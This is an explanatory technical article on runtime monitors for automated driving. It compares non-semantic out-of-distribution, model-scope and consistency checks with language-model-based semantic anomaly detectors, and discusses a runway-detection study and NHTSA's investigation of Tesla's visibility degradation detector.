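# Runtime monitors and semantic anomaly detectors in autonomous driving: what each catches and how to combine them

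## Background: how a driving system works and why it is monitored

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that carry out the whole task of driving, including steering, braking, watching the road, and deciding when to overtake or give way. A runtime monitor is a component that checks such a system while it operates and warns when its behaviour may be unreliable. Engineers fit monitors because testing cannot cover every street a vehicle will meet. In supervised systems, a person does much of this monitoring. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a driver who no longer steers but watches the road, ready to take control at once. A driverless taxi has no such driver, so the warning has to come from software or from someone working remotely.

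### From sensors to steering

A car with a conventional driving system is travelling at 40 km/h on an ordinary two-lane street with parked cars on the right. It is approaching a pedestrian crossing where the traffic light is green for vehicles and a woman is waiting at the kerb.

The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the street many times a second. Localization software matches the recordings against a map to work out where the car is. The perception module turns the data into a list of objects, here parked cars, one pedestrian and one green light, with their positions and speeds. The prediction module uses that list to forecast how everything will move over the next several seconds, and in this case it forecasts that the pedestrian will stay where she is. The planning module picks a path and a speed, perhaps a little further from the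 kerb than before, and the control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Engineers call this chain the driving stack. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that its modular form makes debugging easier, since a team can improve or replace one module without changing the others. But a mistake in one module affects the modules after it. If perception leaves the woman off the list, prediction doesn't forecast her movement and the planner leaves no room for her. A perception error occurs when the model misses an object, reports one that isn't there or gives one the wrong class.

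End-to-end driving replaces some or all of the chain with one jointly trained model. In the purest form, a neural network turns camera images into steering and acceleration, and training adjusts the whole network at once to improve the final driving behaviour. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour the approach, see the turning point in 2024, when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which they say replaced the entire stack with a single network. The term also covers systems with separate parts. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded, and counts the systems it reviews as end-to-end because training couples their parts around the final driving behaviour. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) likewise describes "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep intermediate perception and prediction stages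 but optimise them together with planning under one objective.

In a modular stack, a monitor can read the object list, compare camera detections with lidar detections, and raise an alarm if a pedestrian vanishes between frames. A single end-to-end network may not produce an object list, so unless the monitor has its own perception model, it can use only the inputs, the network's internal values and the final command. End-to-end systems still need a monitor. Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge that a network trained to imitate human drivers can struggle with rare situations because its training data contain few examples of them. Developers add a second stage of training on such situations, partly in simulation, but the quality of the simulation and the choice of reward limit how much this helps.

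### Where the street can depart from the training data

A learned model is most dependable on inputs similar to its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from the training data by some stated measure of similarity. The measure has to be stated because the field has no agreed definition of what makes data OOD, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*.

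Shifts in data are usually described in terms of x, what the sensors record, and y, the correct answer, such as the label "pedestrian". Training data follow some joint distribution p(x, y), and a shift can change one part of it without changing the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines a covariate shift as one that changes p(x) but not p(y | x). For example, a woman at the kerb looks different on camera after dark but is still a pedestrian. A label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y), as when a car moves to a city where many more people walk. A concept shift changes p(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer.

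These formulas describe whole populations of data, but a monitor must handle one street at one moment. For that, it is more useful to ask where in the driving system the difference first appears. We distinguish four such places, and a single change to the street above can illustrate each one.

Some faults occur at the level of the sensor signal. If a wet leaf lands on the windscreen in front of the camera, the image changes even though the street has not. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) lists such a leaf, along with dirt and dead pixels, as a fault that spoils part of an image, while glare can spoil all of it.

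An example at the level of one model's output is the same scene without the leaf, but with the woman on crutches. The image is sharp and everything else in it is familiar, but a detector trained on few images of people on crutches may miss her or mislabel her. Breitenstein and colleagues give nearly the same example, as well as one of a bear in a residential street.

An anomaly can also occur at the level of the whole scene, as when the woman again walks unaided but sixty people with banners stand around her on the road. Each of them is a pedestrian, and the detector may label all sixty correctly, but the training data contains no example of so many pedestrians in that place. Breitenstein and colleagues call it a collective anomaly when known objects appear in unusual quantities, and a contextual anomaly when a known object appears in an unusual location, such as a tree lying across the street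 after a storm.

At the level of the action, suppose the demonstrators have left and a police officer stands beside the green light with a raised palm. Perception correctly reports a person and a green light, but a planner that obeys the light drives on when it should stop. The correct response has reversed even though the image has barely changed. This is close to a concept shift, but not exactly one, because the officer is visible in x and a better model could have learned what the raised palm means. Breitenstein and colleagues give a purer example, in which a car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel in Britain. An empty two-lane road looks much the same there, but the car must use the other lane. They classify this as a domain change, along with heavy snow, so the boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention.

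Their own scheme has five levels, ordered by how hard each should be to detect, from easiest to hardest: pixels, domains, objects, scenes, and scenarios that unfold over several seconds. The order is theoretical, but it plausibly predicts that a leaf on the glass is easier to detect than an officer whose gesture overrides a traffic light.

### What a monitor computes

A monitor can take its input from any point in the stack, such as the raw image, a detector's confidence in a label, the object lists from two different sensors, or the planned path. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a filter, which uses features of the driving model itself, from a wrapper, a second algorithm placed around the model. A filter needs less computation, but a wrapper makes its own prediction, which matters when the driving model is confident and wrong.

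Many monitors work on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, that a model computes from an input so that similar inputs have nearby vectors. Two photographs of the crossing on different sunny mornings would have nearly the same embedding, while the embedding of a photograph of the crossing under floodwater would be farther away. A monitor can use the distance from a new image's embedding to those of the nearest training images as an anomaly score. But closeness depends on what the embedding model has learned to represent, and the crossing with the police officer may well be close to the ordinary crossings.

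To turn a score into an alarm, the designer sets a threshold above which the monitor warns. The true-positive rate is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal observations that raise one. Suppose that 1,000 camera frames include 20 anomalies, and that at a given threshold the monitor flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 normal frames. The true-positive rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%, but 49 of the 67 alarms are false. With a lower threshold, the monitor would catch more anomalies and also raise more false alarms. For this reason, Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

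The more often a monitor runs, the lower its false-positive rate needs to be. One that checks the road twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 72 false alarms in an hour of uneventful driving. These would tend to cluster because successive frames resemble each other.

### What an alarm can set off

An alarm may only mark a recording for engineers to study later, or it may bring in a human operator or change how the car drives. The right response depends partly on whether the car is still where its makers intended it to drive. Runtime monitoring is different from what regulators call "in-service monitoring", which refers to the data that manufacturers collect about a fleet's safety record.

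The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A taxi service might confine its cars to the mapped streets of one city, below 70 km/h and never in snow. Being outside the ODD is different from being out of distribution (OOD), despite the similar abbreviations. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign with only a handful of training images is inside it but may still be out of distribution for the model. The model can also fail to learn signs that the training data covered well enough. A monitor that only checks whether the car has left its ODD will miss both the rare sign and the badly learned one.

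A fallback is a prepared alternative to normal driving. Standards use the word narrowly. Standardland's *fallback* entry defines it as a person taking over the driving, or the system bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, after a failure or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Roboticists use the word more broadly, to include responses such as slowing to 20 km/h or asking a remote operator for advice. The broad sense suits monitors better because these responses are often more sensible when an alarm is uncertain.

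The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue safely, for instance parked on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. This definition is close to the one in the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A stopped car can still be unsafe, so a monitor creates a danger if its false alarms halt the car in the middle of a junction. When negotiators were drafting United Nations rules on automated driving, SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) pointed out that the text did not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report a stop in one.

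### Why the whole system is the unit that counts

Sinha and colleagues argue that a component's error matters only through its effect on the whole system. They observe that machine learning research mostly asks how far a model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar data, whereas a robot's designers need to know whether the robot still does its job when that model runs in a feedback loop with sensors, planners and controls. In their example, a delivery drone's detector misses an unfamiliar bird far away and then a tree close by, but only the second miss is likely to cause a crash. Similarly, in the street scene above, missing the woman at the kerb is likely to cause a crash, while missing a pedestrian behind a fence 150 metres away is not.

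A monitor needs to do more than report that a model is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues want measures of how uncertainty in one output affects the decision. They add that a model can be unreliable even without distribution shift, because any finite training set represents some rare inputs badly. A car usually meets one kind of weather on a trip, so its errors cluster in time, and a miss that is harmless in a single frame may be fatal if it persists for thirty. Since a robot must always take some action, even after an alarm, Sinha and colleagues argue for designing the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together. For example, a drone that responds to an alarm by landing on a busy road creates a new hazard.

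The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its running examples are a drone and household robots, but I see no reason why its argument wouldn't also apply to cars.

A system can also fail when no component has made an error. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) cites Tesla cars that reacted to unlit traffic lights carried on a truck. The detections were arguably correct, so a check on the detector alone would have found no error.

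### Two kinds of runtime monitor

Cases like that one have led researchers to build "semantic detectors" on language models. The distinction between these and "runtime monitors" is loose, because both run at runtime. Elhafsi and colleagues ran their language-model detector on a simulated car's camera observations twice a second, alongside two conventional OOD detectors. The two kinds differ in the sort of check they make.

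A non-semantic monitor checks signals, model confidence, statistical similarity, consistency or physical limits, without interpreting what the scene means. It might measure how blurred the image is, or check whether radar and camera both detect something at the kerb. A semantic monitor uses a language model or a vision-language model (VLM) to judge whether the meaning of a scene could lead the vehicle to act wrongly. A VLM takes images and text as input and outputs text. Given the picture of the crossing and asked whether anything in it could mislead an automated car, a useful VLM would mention the officer's raised palm.

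The literature uses the word "semantic" in two ways, which can mislead readers. In "semantic monitor", it refers to what the scene means for the driving task, and the police officer is the central example. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for changes in the labels, such as the arrival of a new class, and *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses "semantic corner case" only for new objects in an otherwise familiar image. Under this second usage, a bear on the road is a semantic case, but the police officer is not, because a person is not a new kind of object.

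## Monitors that do not interpret the scene

Engineers use non-semantic monitors to check three things that are easy to confuse: whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain (ODD), whether the input is unlike the training data, and whether the model's output is wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates the three for aircraft that find a runway by camera, and its scheme also suits cars.

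### Three questions that come apart

An ODD monitor compares measurements such as position and speed with ranges the designers specified in advance. It usually needs sensors besides the camera, since an image may not show that the car has left the mapped district. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify them one by one.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for monitors that examine only the input and perhaps some accompanying data. If a monitor reads the driving model's internal values instead, an alarm could mean that the input is unusual or that the model has misread a normal input, and there is no way to tell which.

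An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs that the model is making an error. The model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. Nobody can map that set in full, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image. Dario and colleagues count most of what the literature calls OOD detection as OMS monitoring, and they want researchers to judge these monitors by whether they catch the model's mistakes.

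Suppose the woman at the crossing is wearing an inflatable dinosaur costume. Few training images look like that, so an OOD monitor should raise an alarm. Yet the detector may well generalise and label her a pedestrian from her legs and her place at the kerb, in which case the car behaves correctly and the alarm is a nuisance. The next day she wears a grey coat in front of a grey wall, and the detector misses her, even though the light is good, the street is on the map and the training set holds thousands of similar pictures. Dario and colleagues call this an in-distribution error. Even perfect ODD and OOD monitors would miss it. One known source of such errors is adversarial attacks, which make the model fail by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice.

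### Checking the sensor and the picture

The simplest monitors check the hardware. They can confirm that each camera delivers a new frame on time, that the frame differs from the previous one (a frozen camera keeps sending the same image), and that the lidar receives about as many returning pulses as usual. These checks catch dead, frozen and badly soiled sensors, but they cannot detect when the perception model misreads a clear image.

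Visibility checks measure properties of the image itself. The OOD monitor that Dario and colleagues built computes four: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property's values in the training images and mark off the extreme tails, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor flags an image if any of the four properties falls in a tail. If each check alone wrongly flags 1% of normal images, the four together can wrongly flag up to 4%.

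Fog removes edges and washes out colour, while glare raises brightness, so both tend to give an image unusual values on these measures. A wet leaf that covers 3% of the frame barely changes an average over the whole image, even if it hides a pedestrian at the kerb. Designers can divide the image into tiles and check each one, but this creates many more chances for a false alarm.

### Distance in feature space

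A bear photographed in good light has ordinary brightness and ordinary edges. To notice it, a monitor needs richer features, such as an embedding. The designer passes every training image through a network and collects the embeddings. From them the designer computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding z is then

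D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation less weight in directions where the training data vary a lot and more weight where the data hardly vary.

An embedding might have only two numbers, one that rises with the number of people in view and one that rises with the number of shopfronts. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because busy streets have plenty of each. Image A, at (2, 2), shows many people and many shops, while image B, at (2, −2), shows as many people but almost no shops. Both lie 2.83 from the mean in straight-line distance. The Mahalanobis distance D is given by D² = (z₁² + z₂² − 1.6 z₁z₂) / 0.36, so D is √(1.6 / 0.36) ≈ 2.1 for A and √(14.4 / 0.36) ≈ 6.3 for B. If the training embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of them have a D below about 3.03, so a threshold there flags B but not A.

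Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning. To estimate Σ well enough to invert it, designers need either many more training images than there are dimensions or a small correction to the matrix. The embeddings may also form several clusters, such as one for motorways and another for shopping streets, so the overall mean falls in empty space between them. Designers can fit a separate mean to each cluster and use the smallest distance, or drop the Gaussian assumption and measure the distance to the nearest training examples.

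Either way, the result depends on the embedding. A network that has learned to recognise pedestrians in any weather may have learned to discard information about the weather, which makes its embedding poorly suited to detecting fog. A large distance can also come from a difference that does not matter for driving, such as unfamiliar Christmas lights along a street.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained on normal images. The encoder compresses an image x into a short code and the decoder rebuilds an image x̂ from that code. During training, the developer adjusts both so that the copy resembles the original. In use, the monitor computes the mean squared difference over the n pixel values,

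e(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The pair has learned to compress only what occurs in normal streets, so it should rebuild an unfamiliar object badly. The method needs no labels, and a map of the error pixel by pixel shows where the trouble is.

The weakness of an autoencoder monitor is that its reconstruction error also depends on how hard an image is to compress. Sunlit leaves can produce a large error because they contain fine detail, even though trees are common. A plain grey mattress on the road is easy to reconstruct, so it produces little error. Fog smooths the image and can lower the error while hiding a pedestrian. A longer code helps the autoencoder reconstruct unfamiliar scenes as well as familiar ones, which shrinks the difference in error that the monitor depends on.

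### Asking how firmly the data fix the answer

A classifier usually gives each label a probability, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the highest one is low. This check takes almost no computation. But a network can give a wrong label a high probability, and many networks that estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the kerb, output a single number with no probability.

Ensembles avoid this problem by training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. The networks agree on inputs like the training data because they were all trained to fit it, but their answers can diverge on other inputs, where training did not constrain them. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to the kerb as 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 metres, a variance of 0.004. On a flooded street they answer 2.0, 3.5, 0.8, 2.9 and 1.3 metres. The average is almost the same, but the variance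 is about 1, so the monitor warns. This method requires training and running five networks. They also share their training data, so if that data mislabelled people on crutches, all five may make the same mistake.

SCOD, short for Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection, draws a comparable signal from one network that its developers have already trained. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. If switching among those settings would change the prediction for a new image, the training data never really determined that prediction. Their score is

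Unc(x) = Tr(F(x) Σ\*), where Σ\* = ½ (M F_D + I / (2ε²))⁻¹.

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix for the new input, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the prediction. F_D is the average of the same matrix over the M training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how widely the weights could vary before any data were used. Σ\* describes how much the weights can still vary given the training data, and it is large in directions that the training inputs did not constrain. It is a different quantity from the covariance of embeddings above. The trace, Tr, adds up how strongly the new prediction depends on this remaining variation in each direction.

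For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures kerb edges, x₂ measures banner cloth, and the output noise has variance 1. In all 1,000 training images x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the data determine w₁ closely but do not constrain w₂. With ε = 1, the diagonal entries of Σ\* are about 0.0005 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. An ordinary street (1, 0) scores 0.0005. The same street with banners (1, 1) scores about 1, roughly 2,000 times as much, because the output now also depends on w₂. A street with far stronger kerb edges than any in training (3, 0) looks unusual but scores only 0.0045, because its output still depends only on w₁.

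A network may have millions of weights, so a matrix with a row and a column for each would be too large to store. Sharma and colleagues keep only the k directions that the training data constrain most. They find these with matrix sketching, which multiplies each training example's contribution by random matrices that shrink it and adds up the results in a single pass through the data. Leaving out the other directions can only raise the score, so the approximation errs towards caution. On the road, the monitor uses one backward pass through the network per output number to compute how the new prediction would respond to changes in the weights, then compares the result with the stored directions.

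Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on three regression and three classification tasks, including one with images from a camera on an aircraft's wing. They trained the network for the aircraft task only on images from clear mornings and used other hours and weather as the unfamiliar data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday things, the full version did worse than the uncertainty in the network's own output, although its AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Restricting the analysis to the last 15% of the layers helped, perhaps because early layers detect generic patterns that occur in almost any image. The other tasks used handwritten digits and measurements of wine, so the results are encouraging for the method but provide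 little evidence of its error rate in traffic. SCOD also cannot catch a wrong answer that the network learned firmly from its training data.

### Consistency and physical limits

A monitor can also compare outputs with each other. If the camera places the pedestrian 24 metres away with a standard error of 2 metres, and the lidar places her at 18 metres with a standard error of 0.1 metres, the normalised disagreement is

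|24 − 18| / √(2² + 0.1²) ≈ 3.0.

This is the one-dimensional Mahalanobis distance again. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, a value of 3 or more should occur about 3 times in 1,000 comparisons. The monitor must first match the two sensors' detections of the same person, which is hard in a crowd. It must also distinguish suspicious missing detections from expected ones, since a camera can detect a painted line that radar cannot. Disagreement shows that at least one sensor or model is wrong, but not which one. If a single cause, such as heavy snow, has degraded both sensors, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

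Comparisons over time work similarly. A pedestrian who moves 5 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart would be travelling at 180 km/h, so one of the two positions must be wrong. Dario and colleagues cite monitors that check for labels that flip, objects that vanish, and detection boxes with implausible sizes or positions. Writing such rules requires expert knowledge of the application. The rules also produce false alarms when someone steps out from behind a van, and they miss consistent errors, such as a pedestrian the detector overlooks in every frame.

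Checks of the planned trajectory come last in the chain. They test whether the path stays on the road, keeps clear of every reported object and demands no more grip than the tyres have. On a bend of radius r, the sideways acceleration is v²/r. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, a radius of 20 metres gives 6.2 m/s², which may be too much for a wet road. The car must also be able to stop within the space it knows to be clear. For a reaction time t and braking at b, the stopping distance is

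d = vt + v²/(2b).

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15.8 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 10 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian steps onto the crossing 14 metres ahead, the monitor should reject a plan that approaches at 40 km/h but might accept one at 30 km/h.

These rules apply to any planner, including an end-to-end network, as long as the monitor has its own estimate of where the obstacles are. If that estimate misses a pedestrian, a plan to drive through the space where the pedestrian is standing passes every test. A plan to drive past the police officer at a legal speed in a clear lane also passes.

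### What three monitors caught on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues combined an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor for YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network that they trained to find runways in LARD, a public dataset of landing images. They defined the ODD by six permitted ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, and 64% of LARD's 12,212 training images fell within these ranges. They discarded the rest, trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five other runways.

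The ODD monitor compared each image's recorded position and attitude with the six ranges. The OOD monitor was the four-property check described above. The OMS monitor was built from the values in the layer just before the output, collected whenever the network correctly detected a training runway. These vectors were grouped, and each group was given a box that spanned its smallest to largest value in every dimension. The monitor raised an alarm when a new detection's vector fell outside all the boxes. The ODD and OOD monitors ran before the network, and the OMS monitor ran after it.

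The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, detected one that wasn't there, or drew a box that overlapped the true box too little. The table's middle three columns are percentages of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
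|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors. Their separate gains add up to 12.7 points, and the combination gained 9.7, about three quarters of that. Dario and colleagues describe the combined gains as nearly matching the sum, and take this as evidence that the three kinds complement each other. But gains that roughly add up are weak evidence that monitors detect different problems. Three monitors that rejected images independently and at random, each as often as its real counterpart, would have reached about 85% of the sum of their separate gains. The last column also shows that the ODD and OOD monitors barely beat random rejection.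 The network erred on 20.2% of all images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would find errors in about 20% of its rejections. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and caught errors in 9.7% of the test images, while random rejection at that rate would have caught errors in 8.2%.

The same figures measure the kind of failure in the grey coat example. The network still erred on 19.5% of the images that passed both the ODD and the OOD monitor, almost the same as its error rate without monitors. Operators could infer almost nothing about whether the output was right from knowing that an image was within the specified conditions and statistically ordinary. The OMS monitor did better because it examined the network's response.

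The OMS monitor lost its advantage in a second experiment, where Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with fog, noise, brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected all of them, while the OMS monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of images, possibly because noise disturbs the internal values it relies on. The OOD monitor also did badly under medium frosted blur. The network failed on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught errors in only 6.0%, since this blur evidently left the four properties mostly within their usual ranges.

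In the strongest fog, the network still handled about 71% of the images correctly, but the OOD monitor rejected about 95% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this caution acceptable where corrupted images are rare. But cars on a winter coast often meet fog, and a car in a traffic lane lacks options that an aircraft has when it abandons a landing. Dario and colleagues concede that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system. The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones may separate errors from correct outputs more cleanly.

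### Tesla's degradation detector

The harm from a weak visibility check depends on when it warns the driver as well as how often. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has spent two years investigating one such check, in Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar and rely on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla then developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras, and warn the driver.

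On 28 November 2023 a car with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the car, a 2021 Model Y, struck a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, citing four crashes and covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles, a figure that Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* takes from the news site Electrek. Jalopnik adds that this stage often precedes a recall. NHTSA (2026) said the analysis would assess whether the system detects degradation and alerts the driver with enough time to respond.

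By then NHTSA had identified nine incidents, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relies on Reuters, reports that the agency is examining whether six more crashes are related. The true number may be higher, since limits in Tesla's data and labelling, according to what it told NHTSA, prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly.

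Tesla's analysis concluded that the updated detector may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes, and it did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

A large training set will contain plenty of fog and low sun, so a monitor that measures only unfamiliarity may accept both. A visibility monitor has to estimate how far the cameras can still see and compare that with the distance the car needs to stop. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres, so even a correct alarm at 50 metres comes too late. A camera-only car also has no radar to detect a vehicle that the cameras can no longer see.

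NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asks for the figures an outsider would need to judge the detector, including its thresholds, its counts of true and false alarms, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training data, and the time between an obstruction coming into view and the alert. The agency also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and needless braking, whether those changes made the detector miss more, and why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras.

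According to FOX 13 Seattle, Tesla says FSD needs an attentive driver who is ready to intervene. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted that the company's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and asked how that was consistent with its public statements. The July request lists several of those statements, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If the ODD did cover all conditions, an ODD monitor could not reject any weather. Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare, and NHTSA has asked for the supporting tests.

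Tesla's answers to the 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and attempts to reduce false alarms. Tesla still had to answer the question about the detector's training data and error counts by 12 August. That answer would show how many missed hazards the company accepted in exchange for fewer false alarms, though Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep the figures confidential.

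## What counts as a semantic anomaly

A car can misread what its cameras record even when they are clean and the light is good. Elhafsi and colleagues start from two such failures. In one, a Tesla encountered a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. The Tesla's display showed a stream of lights passing through the car, and Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, disengaged. In the other, Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. The evidence is a news article and a YouTube video, which show that such failures happen but not how often.

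Elhafsi and colleagues define a semantic anomaly as a system-level out-of-distribution (OOD) input that arises from an unusual combination of individually in-distribution observations. The individual elements of the scene are familiar, but their combination or context can mislead the driving system.

In a semantic anomaly with objects o₁, …, oₙ and a set of relations r between them, each p(oᵢ) is high but p(o₁, …, oₙ, r) is very low. The relations are essential because trucks and traffic lights share a camera frame at almost every busy junction, and only a traffic light on a truck is rare.

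### The argument from a correct detection

Elhafsi and colleagues use the truck to argue that monitoring individual components is not enough. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The detector reports a traffic light on the truck, and the report is correct.
2. A monitor that checks the detector's correctness stays silent when the report is correct.
3. The car still acts wrongly, because its planner treats the light as a signal to obey.
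4. So no monitor of this type can warn of the failure, however accurate it is.

Let E be the event that the detector errs and F the event that the car acts wrongly. Then

P(F) = P(F | E) P(E) + P(F | not E) P(not E).

A correctness monitor estimates P(E). For a perfect detector facing the truck, P(E) is 0, but P(F) may be close to 1.

Whether the detection is correct depends on what the label means, and Elhafsi and colleagues call it only "arguably" correct. They note that common driving datasets such as BDD100K do not separate working traffic lights from lights a driver should disregard. An engineer could argue that the detector was just never taught the class "inactive cargo". If the labels were "light in service" and "light as cargo", the truck would cause an ordinary misclassification, which a good monitor of the detector might catch.

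Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, come close to this view. They collected twelve publicly documented failures and identified which part of the driving system each one affected. For the truck they named both perception and planning, reasoning that perception mistook the cargo for working roadside signals. They held perception at least partly responsible in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was a car that stopped because it could not interpret a traffic officer's gestures.

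Training a detector to recognize traffic lights carried on a truck as cargo works now that the case is known, but adding a class for each new case works less well as a general policy. A traffic light can also hang in a shop window, be covered with a hood during roadworks, or appear as a reflection in a glass façade. Fifty kinds of object in forty settings make 2,000 classes, most of them with hardly any training images. Elhafsi and colleagues add that engineers usually collect such images after a failure, which in driving means waiting for something dangerous to happen. Still, a semantic anomaly is relative to a particular system, because once a detector has learned "light as cargo", missing the difference is a perception error.

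Both modules can also meet their specifications and still fail together. The detector's designers set out to find traffic lights, and the planner's designers assumed that every reported light governs the road. Neither team was responsible for checking whether a detected light actually does.

The premise about monitors is true of those that check correctness, but conventional monitors can check other things too. A rule that traffic lights do not move would catch the truck. A comparison with a detailed map would flag any stop sign missing from the map, including one on a billboard. Such rules would also raise false alarms at temporary signals, and someone has to think of them in advance. In the 2023 simulation by Elhafsi and colleagues, two conventional OOD detectors caught some of the semantic anomalies. The argument therefore does not show that only a language model can catch semantic anomalies,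 since it does not rule out non-semantic monitors that check something other than correctness.

Finally, whether the car acts wrongly depends on its planner. The simulated planner stopped for every stop sign the detector reported. A planner that ignored signals moving at traffic speed would keep driving behind the truck, so the scene would be unusual but would not make the car act wrongly.

An end-to-end network has no separate detector that could be right while the action is wrong. The definition can still apply, since one can ask whether the elements of the scene were familiar. Elhafsi and colleagues applied it to a robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls, controlled by a single learned policy. The arm mistook the square purple head of a spatula for a purple block. But it also failed about 30% of the time with no distracting object on the table, often for no clear reason, so a failure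 in a semantically odd scene may not have a semantic cause.

### Semantic shift, corner cases and ISO 21448

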